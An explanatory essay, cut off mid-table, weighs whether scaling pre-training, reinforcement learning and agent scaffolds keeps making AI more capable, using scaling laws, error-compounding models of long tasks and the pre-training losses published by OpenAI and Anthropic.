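# Will scaling pre-training, reinforcement learning and agent scaffolds keep making AI more capable?

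## The recipe and the claim made for it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. It has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes to improve the predictions. Today's strongest AI systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, are built around such models. Developers make these systems in three stages. First, in pre-training, the network learns to predict a very large body of text and code. Next, in fine-tuning by reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Finally, the developers put the model inside a scaffold, or harness, which is software that gives it tools, notes, repeated attempts or other agents to work with.

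Since 2020, AI companies have used more and more computation on this recipe, and their systems have become more capable. Researchers disagree about how long that will continue, and disagree more sharply about whether the same recipe can produce systems that do AI research themselves.

### One coding task through three stages

A job given to one of these systems in December 2025 shows what each stage contributes. Every web browser contains a parser, a program that turns a page's HTML code into an orderly tree, and the rules for handling badly written pages are long and detailed. The developer Emil Stenström had used AI agents to write such a parser, JustHTML, in Python, with a public library of tests to check the result. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, then had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 port JustHTML to JavaScript, which took four and a half hours.

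GPT-5.2 first learned to write JavaScript in pre-training. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the procedure. The network starts with random parameters. It receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position it gives a probability to every token that might come next. A formula compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, and an algorithm called backpropagation works out how to shift each parameter to make that token a little more probable. This repeats over trillions of tokens. To predict code well, the network has to learn what makes code predictable, such as which bracket has to close, what a variable forty lines earlier contains, and how the same loop looks in Python and in JavaScript.

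Pre-training produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a Python function followed by the words "the same in JavaScript", it will often produce a decent translation. If asked to port a whole parser, it may continue with a second programmer's request for the same thing, because on internet forums one request often follows another. It also does not reliably produce correct code, because the text it learned from contains many bugs.

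RL fine-tuning supplies that preference. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples of good answers, and then give it problems to solve. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, described the usual method in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). The model takes thousands or even hundreds of thousands of actions or steps of thought to produce a solution, which a grader scores, and the score becomes the training signal for every step. Programming suits this method because a test suite can do the grading. After many tasks like the parser job, a model more often breaks the work into parts, checks odd cases and drops an approach that is failing, because attempts with those habits scored better. Two drawbacks are that the model learns nothing from a long attempt until it ends and that the method needs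 a grader. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, discussed extending RL beyond easily verified work in an interview that The Transcript Desk published as *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*.

Even after RL, the model only outputs text, so it cannot open a file itself. Willison's scaffold was Codex CLI, an OpenAI program that runs in a terminal. A scaffold of this type gives the model the Python files, then repeatedly saves the JavaScript it writes, runs the tests and feeds the failures back as text. This process changes the model's input but not its parameters.

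*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes a similar division of labor, in which pre-training gives a model knowledge, post-training (all the fine-tuning that follows) lets the model access it, and the harness lets the model apply it. The parser job suits this arrangement unusually well, though, because it comes with a ready-made test for almost every requirement, and few jobs do.

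### Loss, compute and capability

Pre-training loss, or log-perplexity, measures how well a base model predicts text that was not in its training data. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, so lower is better. Suppose this text contains the line `return total / len(values)`, and the model has been given the text up to and including `return total`.

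| Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|
| `/` | 0.2 | 1.609 |
| `len` | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| `(` | 0.9 | 0.105 |

The three logs add up to 2.408, so the loss is 2.408 ÷ 3 = 0.803. Raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity, 2.23. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 2.23 equally likely tokens. A model that gave the division sign a probability of 0.3, with the other probabilities unchanged, would have a loss of 0.667 and a perplexity of 1.95.

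With base-2 logarithms, the same sum is the number of bits needed to store the text, which is why Greene treats prediction and compression as one task. The result depends on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, which makes losses hard to compare between companies, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Losses are more useful for tracking one company's models on one fixed text.

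Training compute is the total number of FLOP, a FLOP being one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A rule of thumb gives it for pre-training:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out the corrections takes about four more operations. (Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count.) GPT-3, the model OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹ = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. The writer Gwern Branwen gives the figure as 3,640 petaflop/s-days in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for 86,400 seconds, so this is 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

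The rule leaves out a lot for current systems because it does not cover RL. Sutskever told Patel that, going by what people say on Twitter, companies were already using more compute for RL than for pre-training. He was repeating hearsay, but he is well placed to judge it.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a common measure of what a finished system can do, which neither loss nor compute shows. The research group Epoch AI produces it by combining many benchmark results into one score. GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, scores 154.7, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released three months later, scores 157.9.

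ECI can rise even when loss does not fall. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared reasoning models with downloadable weights and estimated that ECI at a fixed base-model loss has risen 52% as fast as the best ECI scores in that group (confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that is right, a good part of the progress came from something other than better prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

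### The two claims

People who say that "scaling works" may mean either of two things.

- **The weaker claim:** scaling the present recipe will go on producing more capable systems.
- **The stronger claim:** the present recipe, scaled and refined, is enough to automate AI research without a fundamentally new method.

The claim depends on what "refined" means. Better data, more efficient networks, new RL tasks and better scaffolds all count, so long as the system still gets its abilities from next-token prediction and from RL on scored attempts. Value functions are a borderline case. A value function estimates partway through an attempt how well it is going, so training need not wait for the final grade, just as a chess player who loses a piece learns something before the game is over. Sutskever expects value functions to make RL more efficient, but thinks anything they can do is possible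 without them, only more slowly. By his account, they are a refinement. A network that learned mainly from video, or one that kept changing its own parameters as it worked, would be much harder to count as the same recipe.

The stronger claim also extends only to a threshold. Someone can hold it and still believe that scaling alone will never yield every human ability, if they expect automated researchers to find the missing methods.

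Critics as well as enthusiasts have found it helpful to break the argument into steps. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a skeptical essay from the GPT-3 era, laid out the enthusiast's case as a numbered list that opened with the premise that loss would keep falling. For the systems of 2026 the stronger claim needs five premises:

1. Pre-training keeps improving base models.
2. Lower loss and more RL become real capability, on work that people want done as well as on benchmarks.
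3. Scaffolds and memory let that capability work over long tasks, of days or weeks, without the system losing the thread.
4. Companies can supply the inputs: chips, power, data, money, and the engineering to run them all together.
5. AI research is the kind of work this reaches, including the parts that no automatic test can grade, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

A conclusion that depends on five premises can be unlikely even if each premise seems likely. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three. But they are not independent, and strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. For example, Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's published losses as showing that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, while pre-training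 barely improved.

The weaker claim can therefore be true even if pre-training stalls, as long as some part of the recipe keeps turning extra inputs into capability and the inputs keep coming. It can also be true even if each extra unit of compute helps less than the one before, as we would expect from scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict loss from compute.

### From the scaling hypothesis to the laboratories

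The claim took its modern form in 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, which was 117 times larger than GPT-2, and reported that scale greatly improved a model's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples, with no fine-tuning. Branwen had expected the gains to tail off by about 100 billion parameters, but they had not done so at GPT-3's 175 billion. In an essay, Branwen drew a general conclusion, known as the scaling hypothesis, that intelligence is "'just' simple neural units & learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences" at a scale then out of reach, and that networks would become more intelligent as computers grew large enough to run them.

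The scaling hypothesis is broader than either claim about the present recipe, because it concerns neural networks and experience in general. Branwen thought GPT-3 itself was crude, with an obsolete design and only internet text to learn from. A person could accept the hypothesis and still think that companies are scaling the wrong thing. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen concluded that the hypothesis had held up.

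Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned the idea into a forecast with a date in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He extrapolated growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency, then added the gains from what he called "unhobbling", which covers RL, tools and longer reasoning. He concluded that models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. This forecast is close to the stronger claim, and by 2024 RL and scaffolds had become part of the argument.

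OpenAI currently treats pre-training as central. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Pachocki, grants that modern AI uses a variety of methods, but argues that they are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he also expects further transformative capabilities as loss keeps falling, and suggests that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pre-training could come as soon as 2027. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits that model to big bets on pre-training, RL and alignment together. So OpenAI expects to keep inventing as well as scaling, though it is too early to say whether its future inventions will count as refinements. It also has a large financial stake in this view, although Pachocki's post gives away information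 useful to competitors in order to argue for shared safety standards.

### What the doubters deny

Outright doubt about the weaker claim has held up poorly. *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that bigger models would stay relatively weak at abstract reasoning and that little would come of making them bigger. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. The essay was about larger predictors, and GPT-6 Astra was also trained with a great deal of RL, but the essay was still wrong about where the recipe would lead. The best-known doubters now mostly dispute the stronger claim or still larger ambitions.

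In November 2025, Sutskever denied that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and said that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students, one who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and another who practices for 100 and does nearly as well. He would bet on the second to have the better career, and he thinks models resemble the first, only more so. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss has since then been falling about seven times faster than before. Their finding is relevant to how much scaling and refinement could still improve models, but it does not answer Sutskever's complaint about generalization, which concerns how much practice a model needs to learn something new.

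Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues that imitating human text is an unsound foundation for intelligence, because it teaches a model what a person would say rather than what its own actions will lead to. His objection carries some weight because scaling enthusiasts often cite his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argued that general methods that can use more computation win in the end. Sutton still believes this, but he doubts that language models are such a method.

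Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says that training on text alone can never produce human-level AI, according to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). He compares the amount of text a model trains on with the amount of visual data a child takes in. A typical model trains on about 20 trillion tokens of about three bytes each. Nearly all the text publicly available online comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which LeCun rounds to 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, receiving about two megabytes a second through the optic nerve, which also comes to roughly 100 terabytes.

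The sums are right, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because what a person sees mostly stays the same from one moment to the next. Sutskever adds that evolution may have given children a long head start in seeing. He finds it more telling that people also quickly learn mathematics and programming, which their remote ancestors never practiced.

LeCun makes an exception for the same two fields. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) quotes him as saying that, outside mathematics and software development, current AI only replays knowledge humanity has already accumulated. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes how his new company, AMI, is building "world models" meant to understand physical surroundings. The exception would not matter much for a household robot, but it matters a good deal for the stronger claim, because mathematics and software make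 up a large share of AI research.

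## What diminishing returns means

People who expect AI progress to slow often say that scaling has run into diminishing returns. They can mean four different things by it:

- Each extra unit of compute buys a smaller improvement than the one before.
- Results fall short of the fitted scaling law.
- Companies stop increasing the compute they use.
- Each tenfold increase in compute is worth less in practice, even if the loss falls as predicted.

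Because scaling laws are power laws, each additional unit of compute brings a smaller gain than the last, and this was true even in the years when progress looked fastest. In *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, Branwen argues that the phrase really means results worse than the known power laws predict. Researchers can check whether that has happened by fitting a law to small models, using it to predict the loss of a large one, and then training the large one to compare.

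The philosopher Toby Ord draws a related distinction between scaling laws, growth in compute, and the value of scaling. He uses "scaling laws" to mean only the relationship between model size, data or compute and the loss on unseen text of the same kind. He thinks those laws may well continue to hold unchanged, but he has doubts about the other two. In early 2026 he judged that yearly growth in the compute used to pre-train leading models had dropped from more than tenfold to less than threefold. He also thought each tenfold increase was bringing less benefit, possibly because companies had already trained on all the books and had only things like Reddit comments left to add.

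Ord's main example was GPT-4.5, which had about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, and which OpenAI found disappointing and soon withdrew. He added that xAI had scaled furthest but had only about the fifth-best model. Both examples concern products, whose success also depends on price, fine-tuning and engineering. Cotra and Denain's finding that OpenAI's loss has recently fallen much faster also counts against his assessment. Ord was judging only the effect of "just adding more GPUs", not researchers' improvements to efficiency. The weaker claim includes those improvements, so it could be true despite a slump of the kind he describes.

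### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models to find out how a developer with a fixed compute budget should divide it between a bigger model and more text. Their formula for pre-training loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

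E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an infinitely large model with unlimited data. Text is partly unpredictable, since no amount of training will reveal what a novelist is about to name a character. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having finite data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Together, the two terms make up the reducible loss, the only part that scaling can remove.

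The 2022 paper gave the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. With an α of 0.34, doubling the model's size cuts its penalty by about 21%. The team's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the rule of thumb. The paper recommended increasing parameters and tokens at the same rate, so ten times the compute means multiplying each by the square root of ten, about 3.16.

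| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Model penalty | Data penalty | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.25 | 1.94 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 0.17 | 1.86 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.12 | 1.81 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.072 and the second lowers it by 0.051. But the second takes ten times as much additional compute, so each extra FLOP reduces the loss by about a fourteenth as much, as expected under a power law. Over the whole hundredfold increase, perplexity falls from 6.9 to 6.1.

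These numbers come from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 to models of up to about 16 billion parameters, so even the Chinchilla row is an extrapolation. The formula's constants are also specific to one collection of text, one way of splitting it into tokens, and the network designs of the time. Developers no longer follow Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. As the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, that ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. Companies often train a smaller model on far more text than that ratio implies, because the model will be cheaper to use.

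The gain per dollar need not fall fourteenfold when the gain per FLOP does. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, Lu (2026) proposes reading the compute in these formulas as "logical compute", an amount of work that doesn't depend on how efficiently it is done. Better chips and algorithms lower the cost of that work. On this view, progress can stay worthwhile as long as efficiency improves fast enough.

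The same improvements help everyone else, though. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) summarizes a model by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson that compares two developers. One raises its training investment 3.6-fold a year, while the other spends $1,000 on training every time. The big spender first pulls ahead in loss, but the gap then narrows because its extra spending brings smaller and smaller gains, while the small spender gets steadily more out of the same money. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the largest advantages of huge budgets may already be in the past. They allow for exceptions, such as competitive settings where a small difference in performance decides who wins, and training on synthetic data, where a model might learn to do something other than imitate people.

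### Where fitted laws mislead

In *Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Learning*, Lilian Weng describes scaling laws as essentially a way to allocate compute between model size and data, and says their predictability makes them very useful in practice. Researchers have made mistakes both in allocating compute and in making predictions.

An earlier set of laws, from 2020, favored training very large models on comparatively little text. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes the error in the 2020 laws to extrapolating from the early part of training runs, before the models had converged. Other researchers traced most of the disagreement with Chinchilla to the 2020 team's parameter counts, which left out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers. Following the 2020 laws wasted compute. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher,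 a model with four times as many parameters, and beat it on a wide range of tasks.

The Chinchilla paper also had an error. It estimated the best allocation in three ways, and the formula above came from the third. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce that formula. They did not have the original data, so they worked out the size, compute and approximate loss of 240 training runs from the position and color of each dot in the file of a published chart. The printed formula fitted those runs badly.

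They found two causes. First, the printed constants were rounded too heavily. Shortening β from 0.2849 to 0.28 overstates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical run of 100 billion tokens. Second, the fitting software stopped too early because the original team averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers small enough to meet the software's condition for stopping. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this. The paper's margins of error had been a warning sign, since they were so narrow that Besiroglu and colleagues calculated it would have taken some 600,000 training runs to justify them.

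Their re-estimate is E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. With their unrounded values, the reducible loss in the worked example is 0.157, then 0.104 and 0.069. So there is less loss left to remove than the 2022 constants implied, and it falls somewhat faster, by about a third with each tenfold increase in compute instead of 29%.

Correcting the constants strengthened the paper's practical advice. The faulty constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the paper's other two methods and the way the team had trained Chinchilla. The corrected ones imply about 20, which agrees with them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested how sensitive the original analysis was to changes and also confirmed its guidance.

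The episode matters for anyone using Branwen's definition, because a bad fit alone can look just like scaling hitting a wall. Suppose the re-estimate is right and a developer had planned with the constants as printed. A model of Chinchilla's size would come out 0.04 worse than predicted, one with ten times the compute 0.06 worse, and one with a hundred times the compute 0.07 worse.

### Why small gains per step can matter

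A drop of 0.05 in loss sounds trivial. But loss measures one token at a time, and people mostly want finished jobs, which take many steps. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, each step is independent of the others, and any mistake ruins the job. Its chance of getting through H steps is then p^H. Setting that equal to one half and solving gives

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
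|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Raising accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points to a benchmark score, but it makes the jobs an agent can complete ten times longer. When accuracy is high, H, the number of steps at which the agent succeeds half the time, is close to 0.693 divided by the error rate, so halving the errors doubles the length. Users who need 99% reliability on the whole job get the same proportional gain but start from a much shorter job, which helps explain why an agent with impressive results can still be hard to leave unsupervised.

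LeCun used similar assumptions in a 2023 talk to argue the opposite. On a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", he argued that errors compound, so long outputs go wrong. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) agreed that errors compound, but pointed out that small improvements in accuracy compound for the same reason, which short benchmarks will not show.

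The formula does not include how much compute it takes to lower the error rate. Suppose errors per step fell as fast as the reducible loss in the 2022 worked example, by 29% for each tenfold increase in compute. A model that could complete 69 steps would then manage 98 with ten times the compute and 138 with a hundred times. Each tenfold increase adds more steps than the last, but fewer steps per extra FLOP. So rapid growth in task length requires rapid growth in compute or another way to lower the error rate.

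Sinha and colleagues tested the idea on a task simple enough to rule out other explanations. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. They ran Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models of 4 to 27 billion, without letting them reason before answering.

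All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by the fifteenth, fewer than half the runs of the best model, Qwen3-32B, were still free of errors. Larger models lasted longer, and the benefit of size did not seem to be shrinking, although the team chose not to fit a scaling law with at most four sizes per family. Models were nearly perfect at looking numbers up and at adding them when they did only one of these, but they struggled to keep track of the total while doing both.

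Models that were nearly perfect on the first turn had a 50% failure rate by turn 15. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce that rate, so their accuracy must have started higher and then fallen. Sinha and colleagues tested why by rewriting the conversation history. With an error-free history, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the more new mistakes the models made. A predictor trained to continue text will tend to continue a series of mistakes, and making the model bigger did not stop this.

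Letting Qwen3 models reason before answering kept their accuracy steady at turn 100, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have shifted these models from continuing the text towards getting the task right, or that removing the earlier reasoning from the history may have helped. They also measured how many words a model could handle in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while large models that answered without reasoning first failed beyond about six. Taking a majority vote over many answers given without reasoning helped only slightly.

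The models are from 2025 and the task is artificial, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for real work. But the result fits the weaker claim well, because another part of the recipe fixed a weakness that extra size did not.

### Are errors independent and permanent?

The step formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody can repair them. Both assumptions are false in real work, and they bias the formula's estimate in opposite directions.

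Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs by AI agents, most of them on software engineering or general tasks in a computer terminal. For those two kinds of work, they had labels marking each step right or wrong. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% of the time in terminal tasks. After a wrong step, the next was wrong 40.4% and 58.1% of the time. Errors are clearly not independent, though some of the clustering may come from hard tasks, which have more errors throughout.

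Agents can also recover from mistakes. Across the study, they still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they made one. Software agents succeeded after a mistake 72% of the time, but computer-use agents did so only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues credit the software environment, where a failing test exposes a bug and a passing one confirms the fix. Skill at noticing errors doesn't explain the difference, because the software agents' reasoning missed the mistake in 76% of cases.

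The software runs averaged 28 steps. At a 3% error rate per step, the step formula gives a 43% chance of finishing without a mistake. If the agent recovers from its mistakes in 72% of the remaining runs, its success rate rises to 84%. This calculation is too rough to be a forecast because real runs vary in length and difficulty, but it shows that an agent can succeed much more often than its accuracy per step suggests when it has good tests to check its work.

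*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) accordingly treats the step formula as only a baseline and replaces it with a model in which a run can be clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. In one illustration, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without repair, half the runs have failed after about 44 steps. If the agent has a 10% chance of repairing the error at each step, half have failed after about 85 steps, and with a 50% chance, after about 270. The agent makes new errors at the same rate in all three cases.

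The evidence is mixed on whether better models are also better at fixing their own errors. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents fixed 66 of 201 errors in web tasks without help, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's recovery rate was 20.6 percentage points higher than Claude 3.7's on the same tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) cites an older result that suggests the opposite. GPT-3.5, which got 66% of its answers right at first, corrected 26.8% of its mistakes unaided, while a model that started at 94% corrected only 16.7%. The proposed explanation is that a stronger model's few remaining errors are deeper. After correction, the weaker model would still have about 25% of its answers wrong, compared with 5% for the stronger one. The models in the older result also worked without the feedback that agents can get from a test suite, so the newer comparison is a better guide to agents.

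Scaffolds can help too. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes one that lets an agent return to an earlier point and try another route, and reports higher success on long tasks.

Taking a majority vote over several attempts does not fix errors that a model makes most of the time. *LEAD* (2026) examined where reasoning models go wrong in two puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini had a low error rate at every step, so voting could remove most mistakes. In Checkers Jumping, most steps were easy, but on the larger versions o4-mini and GPT-5.2 each got a few steps wrong more than half the time. Raising average accuracy does not fix this unless the model improves on those steps. The hard steps often differed between models, so using more than one model might help.

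A model's accuracy on a step can also depend on how long the job is. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next. The 24-step chains were the first half of the 48-step ones. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when that was the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. Much of the difference seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, also did worse on the early steps of longer tasks. Both models are small, but the experiment shows why we can't simply apply a value of p measured on short jobs to long ones.

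Success rates on long tasks are also not enough to determine how errors build up. The evaluation group METR publishes these rates, plotted against how long each task takes a person. Ord at first thought they fitted a constant chance of failure per minute of human work, but concluded in 2026 that the chance falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the curves cannot establish this, because they could look the same if every task had its own constant failure rate, high for hard tasks and low for easy ones. Most of the hard tasks would fail early, so the runs still going later would mostly be on easy tasks. The failure rate would then appear to fall even though it had not changed for any single task.

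Small gains per step can therefore let an agent complete longer tasks, but the table of steps is not a forecast. An agent can do better than the formula implies when it gets good feedback, and worse when one mistake leads to others or it reaches a step it reliably gets wrong.

### What would count against the weaker claim

Smaller gains from each unit of compute would begin to count against the weaker claim only if the reducible loss became so small that another tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by less than it normally varies between training runs. Even then, the smaller gains would be evidence only about pre-training.

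A more serious sign would be a large model whose loss is clearly worse than the fitted law predicted in advance from smaller models with the same design and data. A single miss could come from a software fault or a bad fit, as the Chinchilla constants show. But if several developers saw misses that grew with scale, and retuning did not remove them, there would be a strong case that pre-training is failing. The weaker claim would then depend on whether RL and the rest of the recipe were still improving.

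If compute stopped growing, scaling would have ended, even if more compute would still have improved models. The claim that scaling will keep making AI more capable would then fail in practice, because it is about what will happen. Several years of flat total compute, with no offsetting gains in efficiency, would be enough to defeat it. The total has to include compute used for RL and for running models, because a company can increase these while holding pre-training steady.

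The best test of scaling's practical value is to compare two models that differ tenfold in compute but have similar data, fine-tuning and scaffolds. If the larger model were repeatedly no better at difficult work lasting hours or days, the weaker claim would be doubtful, even if the loss had fallen exactly as predicted. A tie on short questions would mean much less, because both models may be close to the maximum score, and a gap of half a percentage point in accuracy per step can double the length of the job a model can complete.

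## Whether pre-training is still improving models

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had disappointed some employees who tried it. Orion was better than the company's existing models, but by less than GPT-4 had been better than GPT-3, and some researchers doubted that it was reliably better at coding. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Google and Anthropic were also having trouble with their largest models. Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that "there is no wall".

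OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, Ord's main example of the falling value of scale. Outsiders could not tell whether pre-training was working less well or OpenAI had built an expensive model that few customers needed, because the leading companies kept their pre-training losses secret and benchmark scores mix the effects of pre-training with those of RL. In late 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic published their losses.

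### OpenAI's loss figures

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards as part of a safety proposal. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

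While developing GPT-4.5, OpenAI measured every model on the same text from its own codebase, which it deliberately kept out of the training data. Weights & Biases, a company that sells software for tracking training runs, explains that training data drawn from much of the internet often includes public benchmark questions, or close variants of them, so a high score may partly reflect memory. Private code makes a good test because it avoids this problem.

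According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), GPT-4o and o1 had a loss of 0.904, o3 had 0.902 and GPT-4.5 had 0.876. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, reached 0.761, and an unreleased model from the same month reached 0.732. Perplexity fell from 2.47 for GPT-4o to 2.14 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 2.08 for the unreleased model. Across these three models, the typical probability (geometric mean) given to the actual next token rose from 40% to 47% to 48%.

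GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the models before it, but people were disappointed by how little the improvement seemed to be worth. Raschka takes the newer figures as confirmation that pre-training never plateaued, and thinks it merely became boring while RL and agent harnesses got the attention. Raschka would still like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the x-axis, which would show how much compute the improvement took.

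Cotra, Denain and their METR colleague Tom Cunningham left out the unreleased model and fitted the remaining data with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss falls by 0.022 a year along the first line and by 0.156 a year along the second, which is 7.1 times as steep.

The multiple is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. The chart has only 13 models, and at least seven came out before the break, so at most six determine the steeper slope.

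The chart also shows what OpenAI released, which was not always the best base model it could train. The losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are almost identical, probably because OpenAI built all three on much the same base model and put its effort into RL. Mowshowitz points out that by this measure GPT-5.2, from December 2025, was little better than GPT-4. Yet OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.5 by then. When a company chooses a smaller, cheaper base model for its next product, the line flattens even if the company still knows how to train a better one.

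We can reduce this problem by comparing only the best models. From GPT-4.5 in February 2025 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by 0.115, or 0.066 a year. That is three times METR's earlier slope and less than half its later one. Progress still sped up by this measure, but much of the sevenfold figure comes from which models OpenAI chose to release in 2024 and 2025.

### Anthropic's curve

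Anthropic published the losses of its own models on December 4. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus had 0.295 in February 2024, according to 机器之心. The next three models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, all had about 0.279. In 2026, Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April, Opus 5.5 reached 0.243 in September, and Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, reached 0.237. Anthropic also included three unreleased models, with losses of 0.238 in August, 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November. The November model's loss is 0.012 lower than Fable 5.2's, which is about as much as losses fell from mid-2024 to mid-2025.

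Anthropic's losses are around a third of OpenAI's, but this does not mean that its models predict text better. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Different units alone could produce a gap this large. If tokens average three characters, a model with a loss of 0.9 per token has a loss of 0.3 per character on the same text.

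Percentage changes at least do not depend on the units.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | GPT-4o, 0.904 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.279 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5, 0.876 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.279 |
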